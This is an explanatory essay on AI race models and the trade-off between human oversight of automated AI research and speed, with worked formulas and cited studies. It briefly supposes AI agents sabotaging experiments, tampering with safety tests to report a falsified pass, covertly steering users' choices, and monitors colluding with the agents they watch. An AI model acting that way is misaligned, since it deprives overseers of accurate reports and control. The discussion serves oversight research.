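# AI race models and how much human oversight companies keep over automated AI research

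## Human oversight of automated AI research, and what a race model is

Automated AI research is AI research and development in which AI systems do much of the work of designing, coding, running and judging experiments. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which build some of the most capable AI models, now use those models to help build the next ones. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) uses the term recursive self-improvement for the far end of this trend, where an AI system designs and develops its own successor without people. Anthropic does not claim to have reached that point. People at these companies still choose the main research questions and approve the large steps. But these decisions take time, and competitors may not wait for people to make them. Can a company keep people in charge of its research and still compete if its rivals let AI systems run theirs?

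Economists and AI researchers have built formal models of a closely related problem, in which competitors in a technology race give up safety for speed. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) write that each firm may reason that if it slows down, a rival will press ahead. They also describe an opposing effect, an idea that goes back to the economist Thomas Schelling. Rivals who share an interest in avoiding a bad outcome sometimes restrain themselves without being forced to. Which effect is stronger depends on the assumptions, and models are useful mainly because building one requires writing those assumptions down.

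### What a company can hand over

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, distinguishes three functions that people can keep in AI research: doing the work, reviewing it, and making the decisions. Decision-making has two parts. Direction-setting means choosing which questions to investigate and which experiments to run. Authorisation means approving steps that would be costly or hard to undo, such as starting a large training run, releasing a model, or loosening oversight itself.

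As an example of the work, Anthropic describes a routine upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude, the company's AI model, a little text and access to the computing cluster. Claude tried one setting at a time, isolated the debugging flag that caused the crashes, reproduced the fault and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, while the company says it would normally take two or three days.

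Review looks different. An automated Claude reviewer at Anthropic reads proposed changes to the company's code and looks for bugs and security flaws before the changes merge. Anthropic checked this tool against its own history and found that it would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, its chat site. (It would also, then, have let about two thirds of them through.)

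The example for decisions is a project that Anthropic published in April 2026. The company asked a group of Claude agents to work on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. It scored answers by how much they closed the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in about a week, and the agents closed 97% over 800 cumulative hours. The agents' result did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models. The agents designed every experiment, while people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric.

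Anthropic says that people set the direction of that project, and that this was their only meaningful role. Pistillo and colleagues count the choice of experiments as part of setting direction, so they treat the same project as an early sign that companies are handing over decisions too. The term *human direction* is easier to apply if it refers to people choosing the research questions and authorising consequential steps. By that standard, people still directed the project, though their role was small.

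A company can hand one function over to AI and keep another for people. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. People still set the priorities, judged which results to pursue, and decided whether to scale, pause or deploy a system, and high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of what the agents wrote. AI can also check work that people do, as when an automated reviewer checks code that a person wrote. Anthropic thinks it is probably heading for a mixed arrangement, in which AI systems do most of the development while people continue to set directions and judge results.

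However, the functions depend on each other. Someone who authorises a training run relies on reports of earlier experiments. If agents ran, checked and summarised those experiments, the person can still refuse but may have no independent grounds for doing so. Pistillo and colleagues estimate that people review less than 0.01% of agent activity. They also cite a trial in which participants' AI agents had covert instructions to favour one option, and participants chose that option 86% of the time. A company that hands over review may therefore lose much of its human direction in practice, even if people formally remain in charge.

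*Oversight intensity* is the total human oversight the company keeps, meaning how much of the research process must wait for, or can be changed by, human review and decisions. A rule that no code merges until a person has read it makes the research wait. An alarm that lets a person stop a run adds almost no delay, but the agents carry on until the person acts. In one incident that OpenAI disclosed, a monitoring system flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reading three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours before it was stopped.

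*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight more strictly, as the extent to which an actor understands the research process and exercises informed control over it. Someone who approves changes without understanding them slows the research down but provides little oversight in this sense.

### What a race model contains

A race model needs players, a choice for each of them, a prize and a danger. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes a simple one, in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety precautions, from none to total. A team's score is its capability minus its precautions, and the highest score wins. The winner's project either succeeds or ends in a disaster that is equally bad for every team, and success is more likely the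 more precautions the winner took. A losing team still benefits from a rival's success, but it benefits less the greater its enmity, which is the model's term for how much a team minds losing.

To predict what the teams will do, modellers look for an *equilibrium*, a set of choices from which no competitor gains by changing only its own choice. An equilibrium need not be good for anyone. For example, two companies may both have stopped waiting for human approval, and both may wish that neither had. If neither gains by restoring approval on its own, both will continue without it. A game can also have several equilibria, some much better for everyone than others.

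A *race to the bottom* is a situation in which each competitor lowers safety because the others do or might, until all have less than they would jointly choose. Armstrong and colleagues describe it as a ratchet, with each team cutting its precautions slightly in response to the others' cuts. For example, one lab could gain a few days by letting its agents merge code overnight without human review. If a second lab does the same to catch up, their relative positions are unchanged, but both have less review. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) calls this a collective action problem, in which companies invest less in safety than they would prefer and keep much the same positions in the race.

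A team in the 2013 model may stop cutting its precautions before they reach zero. Cutting them raises its chance of winning, but it also makes its own project more dangerous in the cases where it would have won anyway. The team stops when the added danger outweighs the added chance of winning. If capability matters far more to the outcome than risk-taking does, the teams may not cut precautions at all.

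Two standard games recur in this literature. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by cutting oversight whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if both had kept it. Trust does not help, because a player who is certain that its rival will keep oversight still gains by cutting its own. In a coordination game, each player wants to match the other, so it keeps oversight if it expects its rival to keep it and cuts if it expects its rival to cut. Both keeping oversight and both cutting it are equilibria, and the players' expectations determine which one occurs.

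Race models include both the prisoner's dilemma and the coordination pattern. In the race game of *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), an experiment with language models as players, the unsafe choice gives a higher payoff in any single round, whatever the opponent does, as in a prisoner's dilemma. But the player who makes that choice later faces a growing risk of a setback. Fudenberg and Koh find the coordination pattern when the danger is intermediate, with one equilibrium in which all firms race and another in which they all hold back.

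The companies' own statements give evidence for both a coordination game and a prisoner's dilemma, and the two call for different remedies. Anthropic writes in an essay that it expects it would slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did so too, as a player in a coordination game would. In the same essay it warns that each developer would have a very strong motive to carry on secretly during a pause, since it could come out ahead of those that had stopped, which is the temptation in a prisoner's dilemma. In a coordination game, proof that rivals have slowed may be enough. In a prisoner's dilemma, the companies also need a *common rule*, meaning a limit that binds every competitor at once, or some later penalty that makes a secret cut in oversight unprofitable. Verification could supply part of that penalty, because rivals can respond to a cut they can see.

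### Reading safety effort as oversight

These models cover safety precautions or the speed of development, not how many people should review an AI system's experiments. Applying them to that choice means treating "safety effort" or "slower pace" as oversight intensity. This is a fairly natural reading, since human review, like a safety precaution, takes time and is supposed to make a disaster less likely. But the original variables differ, and so do the losses attached to them. In *To regulate or not* (2019), for instance, players either follow safety procedures, at a cost and at lower speed, or skip them and bear the risk themselves.

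| Model | What a player chooses | What this becomes in terms of oversight | Who bears the danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | A level of precautions, from none to total | How much of the research waits for people | All teams |
| *To regulate or not* | Safe and slower, or unsafe and faster | Keeping or skipping human review | The unsafe player |
| Fudenberg and Koh | A development speed, from a pause to full speed | A pace slow enough for people to follow | Both firms |
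| *Humans Are More Diverse* | Safe or unsafe in each round | Keeping or skipping human review, again and again | The player who chose unsafe |

The main weakness of the translation is that oversight is not the same as safety. Total precautions in the 2013 model guarantee a good outcome, but no amount of human review does. A reviewer who approves whatever the agents propose may take nearly as much time as a careful one and prevent much less harm.

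The translated model can also make the opposite error. If a company replaced some of its reviewers with automated tools, the model would treat this as a cut in safety, when it might have raised safety. Chan and colleagues point out that AI systems leave extensive logs of their work, that continuous monitoring is more practical for agents than for people, and that automated tools might oversee research better or more cheaply than humans can. Pistillo and colleagues are more worried that AI monitors may share blind spots with the agents they watch, or even collude with them. There is little evidence to settle this, especially on human review, and nobody outside the companies can say how much safety an hour of it adds. Apollo Research has planted failures in real agent transcripts to see what two companies' AI monitors miss, but Pistillo and colleagues know of no published test of the same kind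 for the human reviewers behind those monitors.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the danger depends on how far the leading firm's capability exceeds a safety threshold, which rises at a fixed rate whatever the firms do. Human review can therefore help only by slowing the leader down. The model omits the benefit of catching a sabotaged experiment, although catching such things is a large part of why companies employ reviewers.

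The models are therefore a better guide to how much oversight competitors will keep than to how likely a disaster becomes when they cut it. Their predictions about oversight need only assume that it slows companies down and that companies believe it protects them, while their predictions about disaster require that oversight actually protects companies about as much as the precautions in the model do.

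### The assumptions that decide the answer

The time human review takes matters most directly, because competition would give companies no reason to cut review if it took no time. But removing people does not always save time. OpenAI found that over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that its agents completed successfully had involved at least one human intervention.

Extra teams usually increase the danger in Armstrong and colleagues' model, and a front-runner has less room to be careful when its *lead* (the gap in capability between it and the next competitor) is small. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), human players leaned more towards the unsafe choice when they were behind.

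A *private loss* is damage from a company's own failure that falls on that company alone. A company that expects one has a reason to keep its reviewers whatever its rivals do. A *shared loss* falls on all competitors, whoever caused it, so each company bears only part of the damage from its own carelessness and is also exposed to its rivals' carelessness.

The models' results on what rivals can see appear to conflict, but they concern different situations. In Armstrong's 2013 model, knowledge of the teams' capabilities makes the race more dangerous. The teams choose once, and what they know beforehand affects how much risk they take. Fudenberg and Koh find that hidden capabilities make it harder for firms to hold back together. Their firms keep watching each other, and secrecy gives a firm that stops holding back time to build a lead before its rival responds.

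That difference in timing affects whether a company can reverse a cut. Firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can change speed at any moment, while a team that chooses only once cannot reverse its choice. Cuts to human oversight are probably partly reversible. A company can reinstate an approval rule in a day, but Chan and colleagues warn that researchers who give up hands-on work could lose the detailed knowledge of systems and code that they need to spot errors. The company may also employ fewer researchers by then.

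## What human oversight costs in research speed

Before dropping a human review step, a company will want to know how much doing so would speed up its research. Every race model has to assume some exchange rate between safety and speed. Armstrong and colleagues assume a constant rate, with each unit of precaution lowering a team's score by one unit however capable the team is. The rate for human oversight is probably not constant, and a formula from computing helps explain why.

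Amdahl's law describes the limits of adding processors to a computer, which the computer architect Gene Amdahl wrote about in 1967. Extra processors speed up only the parts of a program that can run at the same time. The other parts take as long as before, so they eventually take up most of the running time.

To apply it to research, take a project that would last a year if people did all of it. A share h of the work has to wait for people, who read results, choose experiments and approve large runs at the same pace as before. AI systems do everything else k times faster. The project then takes h + (1 − h)/k years, which gives

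speed-up = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/k)

The letter h stands in for oversight intensity here, but it covers only the oversight that makes research wait, and so leaves out alarms.

Suppose h is 0.2 and k is 10. People still need 0.2 years, AI cuts the other 0.8 years to 0.08, and the project runs about 3.6 times faster than before. With no waiting, it would run 10 times faster than before, so the company loses 64% of the possible speed.

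| AI speed on its part (k) | Speed-up with h = 0.2 | Speed-up with no waiting | Available speed forfeited | Project time spent waiting for people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.67 | 2 | 17% | 33% |
| 10 | 3.6 | 10 | 64% | 71% |
| 100 | 4.8 | 100 | 95% | 96% |

The company keeps the same oversight in every row, but the share of available speed it loses to that oversight rises from 17% to 95%. However fast the AI becomes, the speed-up cannot exceed 1/h, which is 5 here. To keep the loss at 17%, the company would have to cut h from 20% to about 2% when k reaches 10, and to 0.2% when k reaches 100.

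As k rises, a lab also gains more speed by keeping less human oversight than its rival. Halving h from 20% to 10% makes a lab 9% faster if k is 2, 47% faster if k is 10 and 91% faster if k is 100.

How much this matters depends on what the labs are racing for. If the prize goes to the first lab to finish one project, the delay levels off as k rises. Oversight delays the one-year project by about five weeks when k is 2, nine weeks when k is 10 and ten weeks when k is 100. If the prize depends on how much research a lab does, the gap keeps growing with k. When k is 100, a lab that doesn't wait for oversight finishes about 21 such projects in the time its rival finishes one.

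AI development looks more like the race to get the most research done, because each generation of models helps to build the next. Pistillo and colleagues use Amdahl's law to argue that each further step of automation brings a bigger speed-up than the last, so a company that holds back gives up more speed with each step. They think companies lose the most by holding back when they expect an early lead to become permanent. The formula confirms that the speed-ups grow. When k is 100, cutting h from 20% to 10% raises the speed-up from 4.8 to 9.2, and cutting it to zero raises the speed-up to 100.

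Experiments also need computer chips, and Chan and colleagues note that a shortage of computing power could dampen any acceleration. Suppose that another 20% of the original year is computing time that AI cannot shorten. When k is 100, removing all the human waiting then raises the speed-up only from 2.5 to 4.8. Oversight therefore forfeits about half of the available speed, compared with 95% without the computing limit. So a company that is short of chips gives up less speed by keeping its reviewers, and even less if they can read while the chips are busy.

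### How much time agents spend waiting

The best-known figure on how much human oversight slows research comes from an October 2026 study of Anthropic staff. Pistillo and colleagues quote it as saying that Claude sessions are "around 80% idly waiting for human input". Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* says the agents pause for instructions, decisions, feedback or approvals.

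The 80% is a share of time measured after AI has sped up its part, so it does not mean that h, the share of the original work that people keep, is 0.8. If people keep 20% of the original work, sessions spend 80% of their time waiting once k reaches 16. The 80% would also fit a company where people keep only 4% of the work and AI does the rest 100 times faster.

Taken at face value, the figure implies that sessions would run five times faster if they never had to wait for a person. The gain for research as a whole is probably smaller, because one person can run several sessions, and a session may be idle only because that person is busy with another. Five sessions that each work a fifth of the time get as much done as one that works all the time. According to Business Today, by August the agents that Anthropic's employees direct were working six times as many hours as the employees themselves,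 which suggests that many people do run several sessions at once.

Much of the waiting may also have little to do with checking, because agents sit idle when they have finished one task and a person hasn't yet chosen the next. The company can eliminate this idle time only by letting something other than a person choose the next task. That would mean giving up human direction, a much bigger step than dropping an approval.

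The study is better evidence that people's attention has become scarce. Inc. Russia reports that, according to the study, agents work so fast that employees' attention has become the main constraint. Even a non-technical employee would need half the working day to read everything their agents produce. Setting up, directing and supervising AI systems took up 10% of interactive sessions in autumn 2025 and 22% in spring 2026. Anthropic had already written in *When AI builds itself* that human code review was a new bottleneck, citing Amdahl's law to explain why.

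Companies can also reduce h as agents improve. In late 2025, Anthropic reported that its coding agent, Claude Code, completed about 20 actions before it needed human input, up from about 10 six months earlier. This number would rise if oversight slowed research more than before, but it would also rise if agents needed less help, so the figure is consistent with both explanations.

### Review that runs alongside the work

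Amdahl's formula adds the people's time to the AI's time, which is right only if the two never work at once. Their work can often overlap, as when a person reads yesterday's results while the agents run today's experiments. With complete overlap, the project takes the longer of the two times, h or (1 − h)/k.

Overlap helps, but it doesn't raise the maximum speed-up as long as the project has to wait for the reviewers to finish. If h is 0.2, people become the slower side once k passes 4, and the speed-up stays at 5. To go faster, a company has to hire more reviewers, help them read faster, check only a sample of the results, or use results that nobody has checked yet.

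Some Claude Code users seem to have moved towards using results first and checking as they go. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users let about 20% of sessions run without approving individual actions, while users with about 750 sessions do so more than 40% of the time. But the experienced users also interrupt more often, in around 9% of work steps, compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. People who stop approving every action may still be supervising, so counting only approvals would make oversight appear to fall more than it has.

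When people review agents' work in parallel, the agents carry on until someone notices a problem. Anthropic's staff almost always read the transcripts selected for human review within a week, according to Pistillo and colleagues. In that time, an agent that works ten times faster than a person can do ten weeks' worth of human work. If it made a serious mistake on the first day, much of what followed may be useless or dangerous. Pistillo and colleagues also estimate that Anthropic's reviewers can handle about 50 transcripts a week, so clearing 5,000 flags from an incident would take them about two years. As AI gets faster, pausing work for review sacrifices more speed, and parallel review gives less protection.

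Good data exists on what happens to reviewers when output grows quickly, although it comes from ordinary software rather than AI research. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. (A pull request is a proposed code change that colleagues can review before it joins the shared code.) The study covered 196,212 pull requests and compared each developer's output before and after they took up AI tools, relative to colleagues whose AI use had not changed.

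A developer's output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and kept rising as they used it more. The company came close to its target in the tenth month. By then the number of pull requests had grown 3.1-fold and the number of reviewers 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an automated tool reviewed rose from about 19% to about 84%. A larger share of the remaining human reviews were approvals without comment.

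If these percentages cover the same period as the growth in volume, people reviewed more than twice as many pull requests as before, but the number that no person reviewed grew about ninefold. The company's target counted merged pull requests, so it measured the extra speed but not the change in who was reviewing. This case suggests that, unlike safety in a race model, the share of work that people review can fall without anyone choosing to cut it and without a rival cutting first.

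The quality measures did not get worse: developers reversed merged changes no more often than before, and the rate of later fixes stayed flat. Automated reviewers may have made up for the missing human reviews, or those reviews may never have caught much. Some faults may also have yet to surface, since developers reverse a change only after someone notices a problem. He and colleagues caution that developers chose when to adopt AI and how much to use it, and that the company was an unusually favourable setting. The flat rates are some evidence that software companies can reduce human review with little loss of quality, but much weaker evidence that the same holds for experiments where an agent might have a reason to hide what it did.

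Other studies of code review suggest that AI-written code takes more effort to review and often gets no explicit review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, which found that people went through 11.8% more rounds of review on AI-generated code than on human-written code. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most AI-assisted pull requests in open-source projects closed with no explicit review.

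### When people make research faster

Human review can speed up a project as well as delay it. For example, a researcher who spots a mistake early can save the agents a week of work.

Claude's success rate on tasks provides some evidence of this. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half* covers Anthropic's analysis of two million conversations and automated requests from November 2025. When software sent Claude a task directly, its success rate fell to 50% at tasks that would take a person about 3.5 hours. In ordinary chats, Anthropic estimated that the rate would fall to 50% at tasks of about 19 hours. Its researchers attribute the difference to users correcting Claude along the way. Some of the gap may instead arise because people bring different problems to a chat than to an automated system. The models are also old, although OpenAI's more recent figure on human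 interventions points the same way.

In the most detailed test so far on research itself, AI agents worked almost alone. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. They then asked those researchers to grade the agents' work. One paper was about the personas that language models take on, and the other was about detecting when a model's data has shifted away from what it was built for. The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of credit for using the model, and further credit for experiments.

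The agents handled all the engineering except for one software bug, which the team fixed. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. The authors still rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1.

The authors thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and similar to their own early ideas. But the agents gave up on these hypotheses after small tests with hand-picked or artificial data. One had planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five hours. The agents' AI reviewers raised many of the objections that the human graders later made, and accepted no draft in fifteen rounds of self-review. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Both agents stopped with more than half of their model credit unspent.

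A person who spent an hour on the project on the first day might have told the agent that its test was too small to be conclusive. Kirgis and colleagues did not try this, so their experiment shows where human direction could help but not how much time it would save. A repeat on one of the papers, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software, produced much the same failures. Still, the sample is only two papers, and the graders knew they were reading AI-written work. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near.

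These results contrast with Anthropic's project on weak supervisors, where agents with a numerical score to improve did far better than people. Human judgment seems to be most valuable when there is no such score, so an important question is how much of AI research lacks one. Kirgis and colleagues say they do not know. Anthropic argues that most progress is incremental, with researchers scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If that is right, a company could give up much of its human direction and lose little speed.

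Anthropic has also compared Claude's judgment with that of its researchers directly. It took 129 moments from real sessions in which a researcher had taken a detour and asked Claude models what they would do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had made the better choice. Claude Mythos Preview beat the researcher 64% of the time. On 127 other moments, where the researcher had made a strong move, the models won only about 20% of the time. A model with those win rates would beat the researchers overall only if more than about two thirds of their choices were weak. Anthropic does not report the real proportion.

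### How much oversight a company would keep for speed alone

If human oversight both slows research and improves it, research may go fastest with some oversight. The table below illustrates this with invented numbers. It assumes that 30% of a project's output is useful without human involvement, and that this share rises to 70%, 80% and 90% as more of the original work waits for people. Useful speed is the speed-up from Amdahl's formula multiplied by the useful share.

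| Work that waits for people (h) | Useful share (assumed) | Useful speed, k = 2 | Useful speed, k = 10 | Useful speed, k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | 0.60 | 3.0 | 30 |
| 5% | 70% | 1.33 | 4.8 | 11.8 |
| 10% | 80% | 1.45 | 4.2 | 7.3 |
| 20% | 90% | 1.50 | 3.2 | 4.3 |

When k is 10, useful research is fastest at 5% oversight, out of these levels. A company that starts at 20% can make its useful research about 50% faster by cutting oversight to 5%, and competition gives it a strong reason to do so. Cutting further would slow it down, so even a company that cared only about winning would stop at 5%.

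The level of oversight that is best for the company falls as AI speed (k) rises. When k is 2, the company does best with 20% oversight. When k is 100, it does best with none. Without oversight, 70% of the output is worthless, but the agents produce so much that the remaining 30% is still more than the useful output with oversight. At that speed, 5% oversight would be better than none only if less than about 12% of the output without oversight were useful.

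It might be that low for open-ended research. Kirgis and colleagues expect that more time would only have produced longer papers with the same flaws. But two rejections are too few to tell, because two failures in a row would happen about half the time even if 30% of such projects succeeded.

The illustration also assumes that a company can discard bad work without spending time finding it. If people have to find it, some of the delay returns. If AI reviewers could do so reliably, the company would lose one of its main reasons to keep people involved. The AI reviewers in the Kirgis experiment rejected the agents' weak drafts, but they had no good papers to judge, so they might have rejected those too.

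Another problem with relying on speed to protect oversight is that it protects only some kinds. A researcher who recognises a dead end saves the company time. A reviewer who checks whether an agent has tampered with a safety test usually does not, because a project with a falsified pass can move on sooner than one with a reported failure. A company that kept only the oversight that made it faster would therefore have little reason to keep the reviewer.

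## The basic race model: more labs and smaller leads mean less safety

A company that is well ahead may keep a reviewer who only slows its research down, because it can accept some delay without losing the race. Armstrong and colleagues show how to calculate how much. The amount depends on the company's lead and on how much its rivals would mind losing.

### The rules of the race

In the model, each of n teams has a capability, c, that is equally likely to be anything from 0 to μ (mu), and a safety level, s, from 0 to 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, and its project succeeds with probability s.

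A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins and succeeds, and every team gets 0 in a disaster. If a rival wins and succeeds, the other teams get 1 − e, where e is the teams' enmity towards each other. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, give the example of e = 0.4, where a team regards a rival's victory as 40% as bad as a disaster.

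μ measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. A team that drops all its precautions adds one point to its score. If μ is 10, one point usually doesn't change who wins. If μ is 0.1, the least capable team can beat a careful team of any capability by dropping all its precautions. When s stands for human oversight, μ compares the differences in capability between companies with the points a company gives up by keeping full oversight.

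### How a lead turns into safety

Suppose that every team knows every other team's capability, and that the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ (delta). If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can win only by choosing a safety level below s − Δ. It therefore has two options:

- Overtake, and get a payoff of just under s − Δ.
- Stay behind, and get (1 − e)s.

Overtaking is better if s − Δ is greater than (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s > Δ/e. The leader can therefore keep this much safety without giving the runner-up a reason to overtake:

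leader's safety = min(1, Δ/e)

For example, the lead might be 0.2 and the enmity 0.5. If the leader keeps total safety, the runner-up gets almost 0.8 by overtaking and only 0.5 by staying behind, so it overtakes. If the leader keeps safety of 0.4, the runner-up gets 0.2 either way, so it gains nothing by overtaking.

Armstrong and colleagues give this formula, but their argument for the equilibrium explains only why the runner-up does not overtake. It does not explain why the leader does not raise its safety further. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) works out the missing part. The runner-up's safety is 1 − e times the leader's, which is 0.2 in the example, so the two scores are equal. If ties go to the leader, it wins, but it would lose if it became any more careful.

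Adding teams shrinks the average lead. If the capabilities of n teams fall at random between 0 and μ, they divide that range into n + 1 gaps of the same average size. The lead is the gap between the top two teams, so it averages μ/(n + 1). As long as μ is no larger than e, the lead can never be big enough for total safety, and expected safety is the average lead divided by e. With μ and e both equal to 1, expected safety is 1/3 for two teams, 1/4 for three and 1/6 for five, so the chance of disaster is 67%, 75% and 83%.

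When μ is larger than e, some leads are more than big enough for total safety, and the excess is of no use. Taking this into account gives

expected safety = μ/(e(n + 1)) × [1 − (1 − e/μ)^(n + 1)]

which agrees with the formula for disaster risk in the 2013 report. The table shows the results when enmity is at its maximum.

| Importance of capability (μ), with e = 1 | Two teams | Three teams | Five teams |
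|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3% | 3% | 2% |
| 1 | 33% | 25% | 17% |
| 2 | 58% | 47% | 33% |
| 5 | 81% | 74% | 61% |
| 10 | 90% | 86% | 78% |

Adding a third team lowers expected safety the most in the middle of this range, by about 11 percentage points when μ is 2. The drop is about 4 points when μ is 10. It is less than one point when μ is 0.1, because two teams have already given up almost all safety.

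These are averages over many possible races. In any particular race, a new team makes no difference unless it is one of the top two, so a fourth lab that is two years behind the third changes nothing. A new team can even make the race safer by pulling far ahead of everyone else. So if we know how far ahead the leader is, this model gives us no further reason to count the labs.

### Why knowing more can make the race more dangerous

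Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability, and for teams that don't know even that. They thought the second case was close to the state of AI research in 2013, when people knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build.

If teams know nothing, they all choose the same safety and each wins with probability 1/n. A small cut of size ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth es. The same cut adds ε/n to the chance that the team wins and causes a disaster. These effects balance when

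safety = μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1

A team that knows only its own capability, x, chooses

safety = x/(1 + e(n − 1)), up to a maximum of 1

The table compares the winner's expected safety in all three cases.

| Race | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know every capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, μ = 1 | 50% | 33% | 33% |
| Two teams, e = 1, μ = 2 | 100% | 67% | 58% |
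| Five teams, e = 1, μ = 2 | 40% | 33% | 33% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5, μ = 1 | 100% | 44% | 58% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5, μ = 2 | 100% | 81% | 77% |

Ignorance is safest because a team that doesn't know where it stands can't tell whether cutting safety would win it the race. Once teams learn their own capability, the weak ones take more risks, because they will probably lose anyway and their recklessness harms them only if they win. The strong teams don't make up for this. By the two formulas, even the strongest possible team is no more careful than it would have been in ignorance.

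If teams can also see each other's capabilities, the danger comes from close races. A leader that is barely ahead has to give up nearly all its safety, because the runner-up could otherwise win by cutting its own safety slightly.

Whether a race is more dangerous when teams know only their own capability or when they can also see their rivals' depends on enmity and on μ. In the fourth row of the table, seeing the rival makes the race safer, because a weak team that can see it is far behind stops taking risks. With two teams and enmity of 0.5, this holds until μ reaches about 1.7. Above that, close races matter more, and seeing the rival makes the race more dangerous. When teams know only their own capability, a reckless winner is likely only if all the teams are weak. The chance of that falls in proportion to 1/μ^n, while the chance that the top two teams are close falls only in proportion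 to 1/μ. The claim in the 2013 report's summary that danger increases the more teams know about each other is therefore too strong for races with low enmity.

More teams do not always mean more danger. If teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own, an extra team is harmless as long as μ is still at least the enmity (e) times the number of teams (n). For example, five teams with maximum enmity are all completely safe when μ is 5. If teams know only their own capability, extra teams can help, because the winner of a large field is rarely weak. With enmity of 0.5, five teams are safer than two once μ is above about 3.8, but the risk with two teams is only about 5% by then, so extra teams can't reduce it much. If teams know every team's capability, an extra team always adds danger on average, though when μ is large it adds only about e/(2μ), or half a percentage point when μ is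 100 and e is 1.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to share information when capability matters little and enmity is low, and encouraging secrecy when either is higher. They add that secrecy can make it harder to build trust and reach agreements. In models where firms can react to each other, such as Fudenberg and Koh's, observing a rival has a benefit that is missing from Armstrong and colleagues' model.

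AI companies probably fall between the last two columns of the table. They can test each other's released models, but they know much less about the models rivals use internally or how much of the rivals' research those models do.

### What a six-month lead buys

The model doesn't measure leads in months, so applying it to oversight requires converting months into the model's units. Suppose that full human oversight would delay a company by 12 months over the course of the race. A six-month lead is half of that delay, so Δ is 0.5. The table shows how much oversight the leader can keep for other delays and other levels of enmity.

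| Delay from full oversight | e = 1 | e = 0.5 | e = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 12 months | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| 24 months | 25% | 50% | 100% |
| 60 months | 10% | 20% | 40% |

At maximum enmity, the leader can spend at most its six-month lead on oversight. At lower enmity, it can delay for longer than its lead and still win, because the runner-up also spends time on oversight and the lead only has to cover the difference. For example, if full oversight takes 24 months and e is 0.5, the leader keeps half of full oversight, which takes 12 months, and the runner-up keeps a quarter, which takes six. The leader's six-month lead covers the difference.

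As AI gets faster at its part of the research, waiting for people slows a company down more, so the same lead allows less oversight. If the delay from full oversight rises from 12 months to 60, the share of full oversight that a six-month lead allows at maximum enmity falls from 50% to 10%. This can happen even if no company becomes more reckless and no rival catches up.

Enmity matters as much as the lead in this formula, and it need not involve any ill will. It compares two losses:

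e = (value of winning − value of losing) / (value of winning − value of a disaster)

A company that would go bankrupt if it lost, and that regards a disaster as no worse than bankruptcy, has an enmity of 1. A company that values winning at 100, losing at 0 and a disaster at −900 has an enmity of 100/1,000, or 0.1. If its rivals see things the same way, a six-month lead is enough for full oversight even if that oversight delays it by five years. At zero enmity nobody gains by overtaking, so every team can keep full oversight however small the lead is.

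Fear of disaster can therefore end the race even among companies that dislike each other, but only if the leader's rivals are afraid. The leader's safety is limited by what the runner-up would gain from overtaking, so a leader that fears disaster would still have to cut safety if a close rival didn't fear it.

Sharing the prize also lowers enmity. Bova and colleagues study a windfall clause, a promise by AI companies to give away part of any enormous profits. Suppose the winner gives away half, and every company values donated money at 80% of money it keeps. An enmity of 0.5 then falls to about 0.28. A leader that is ahead by 0.2 can raise its safety from 40% to 72%. Its expected payoff rises from 0.40 to 0.65, so it gains by signing even though it expects to win. This works only if the companies believe the winner will pay, and Bova and colleagues accept that a company that had just become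 immensely rich might be able to avoid paying.

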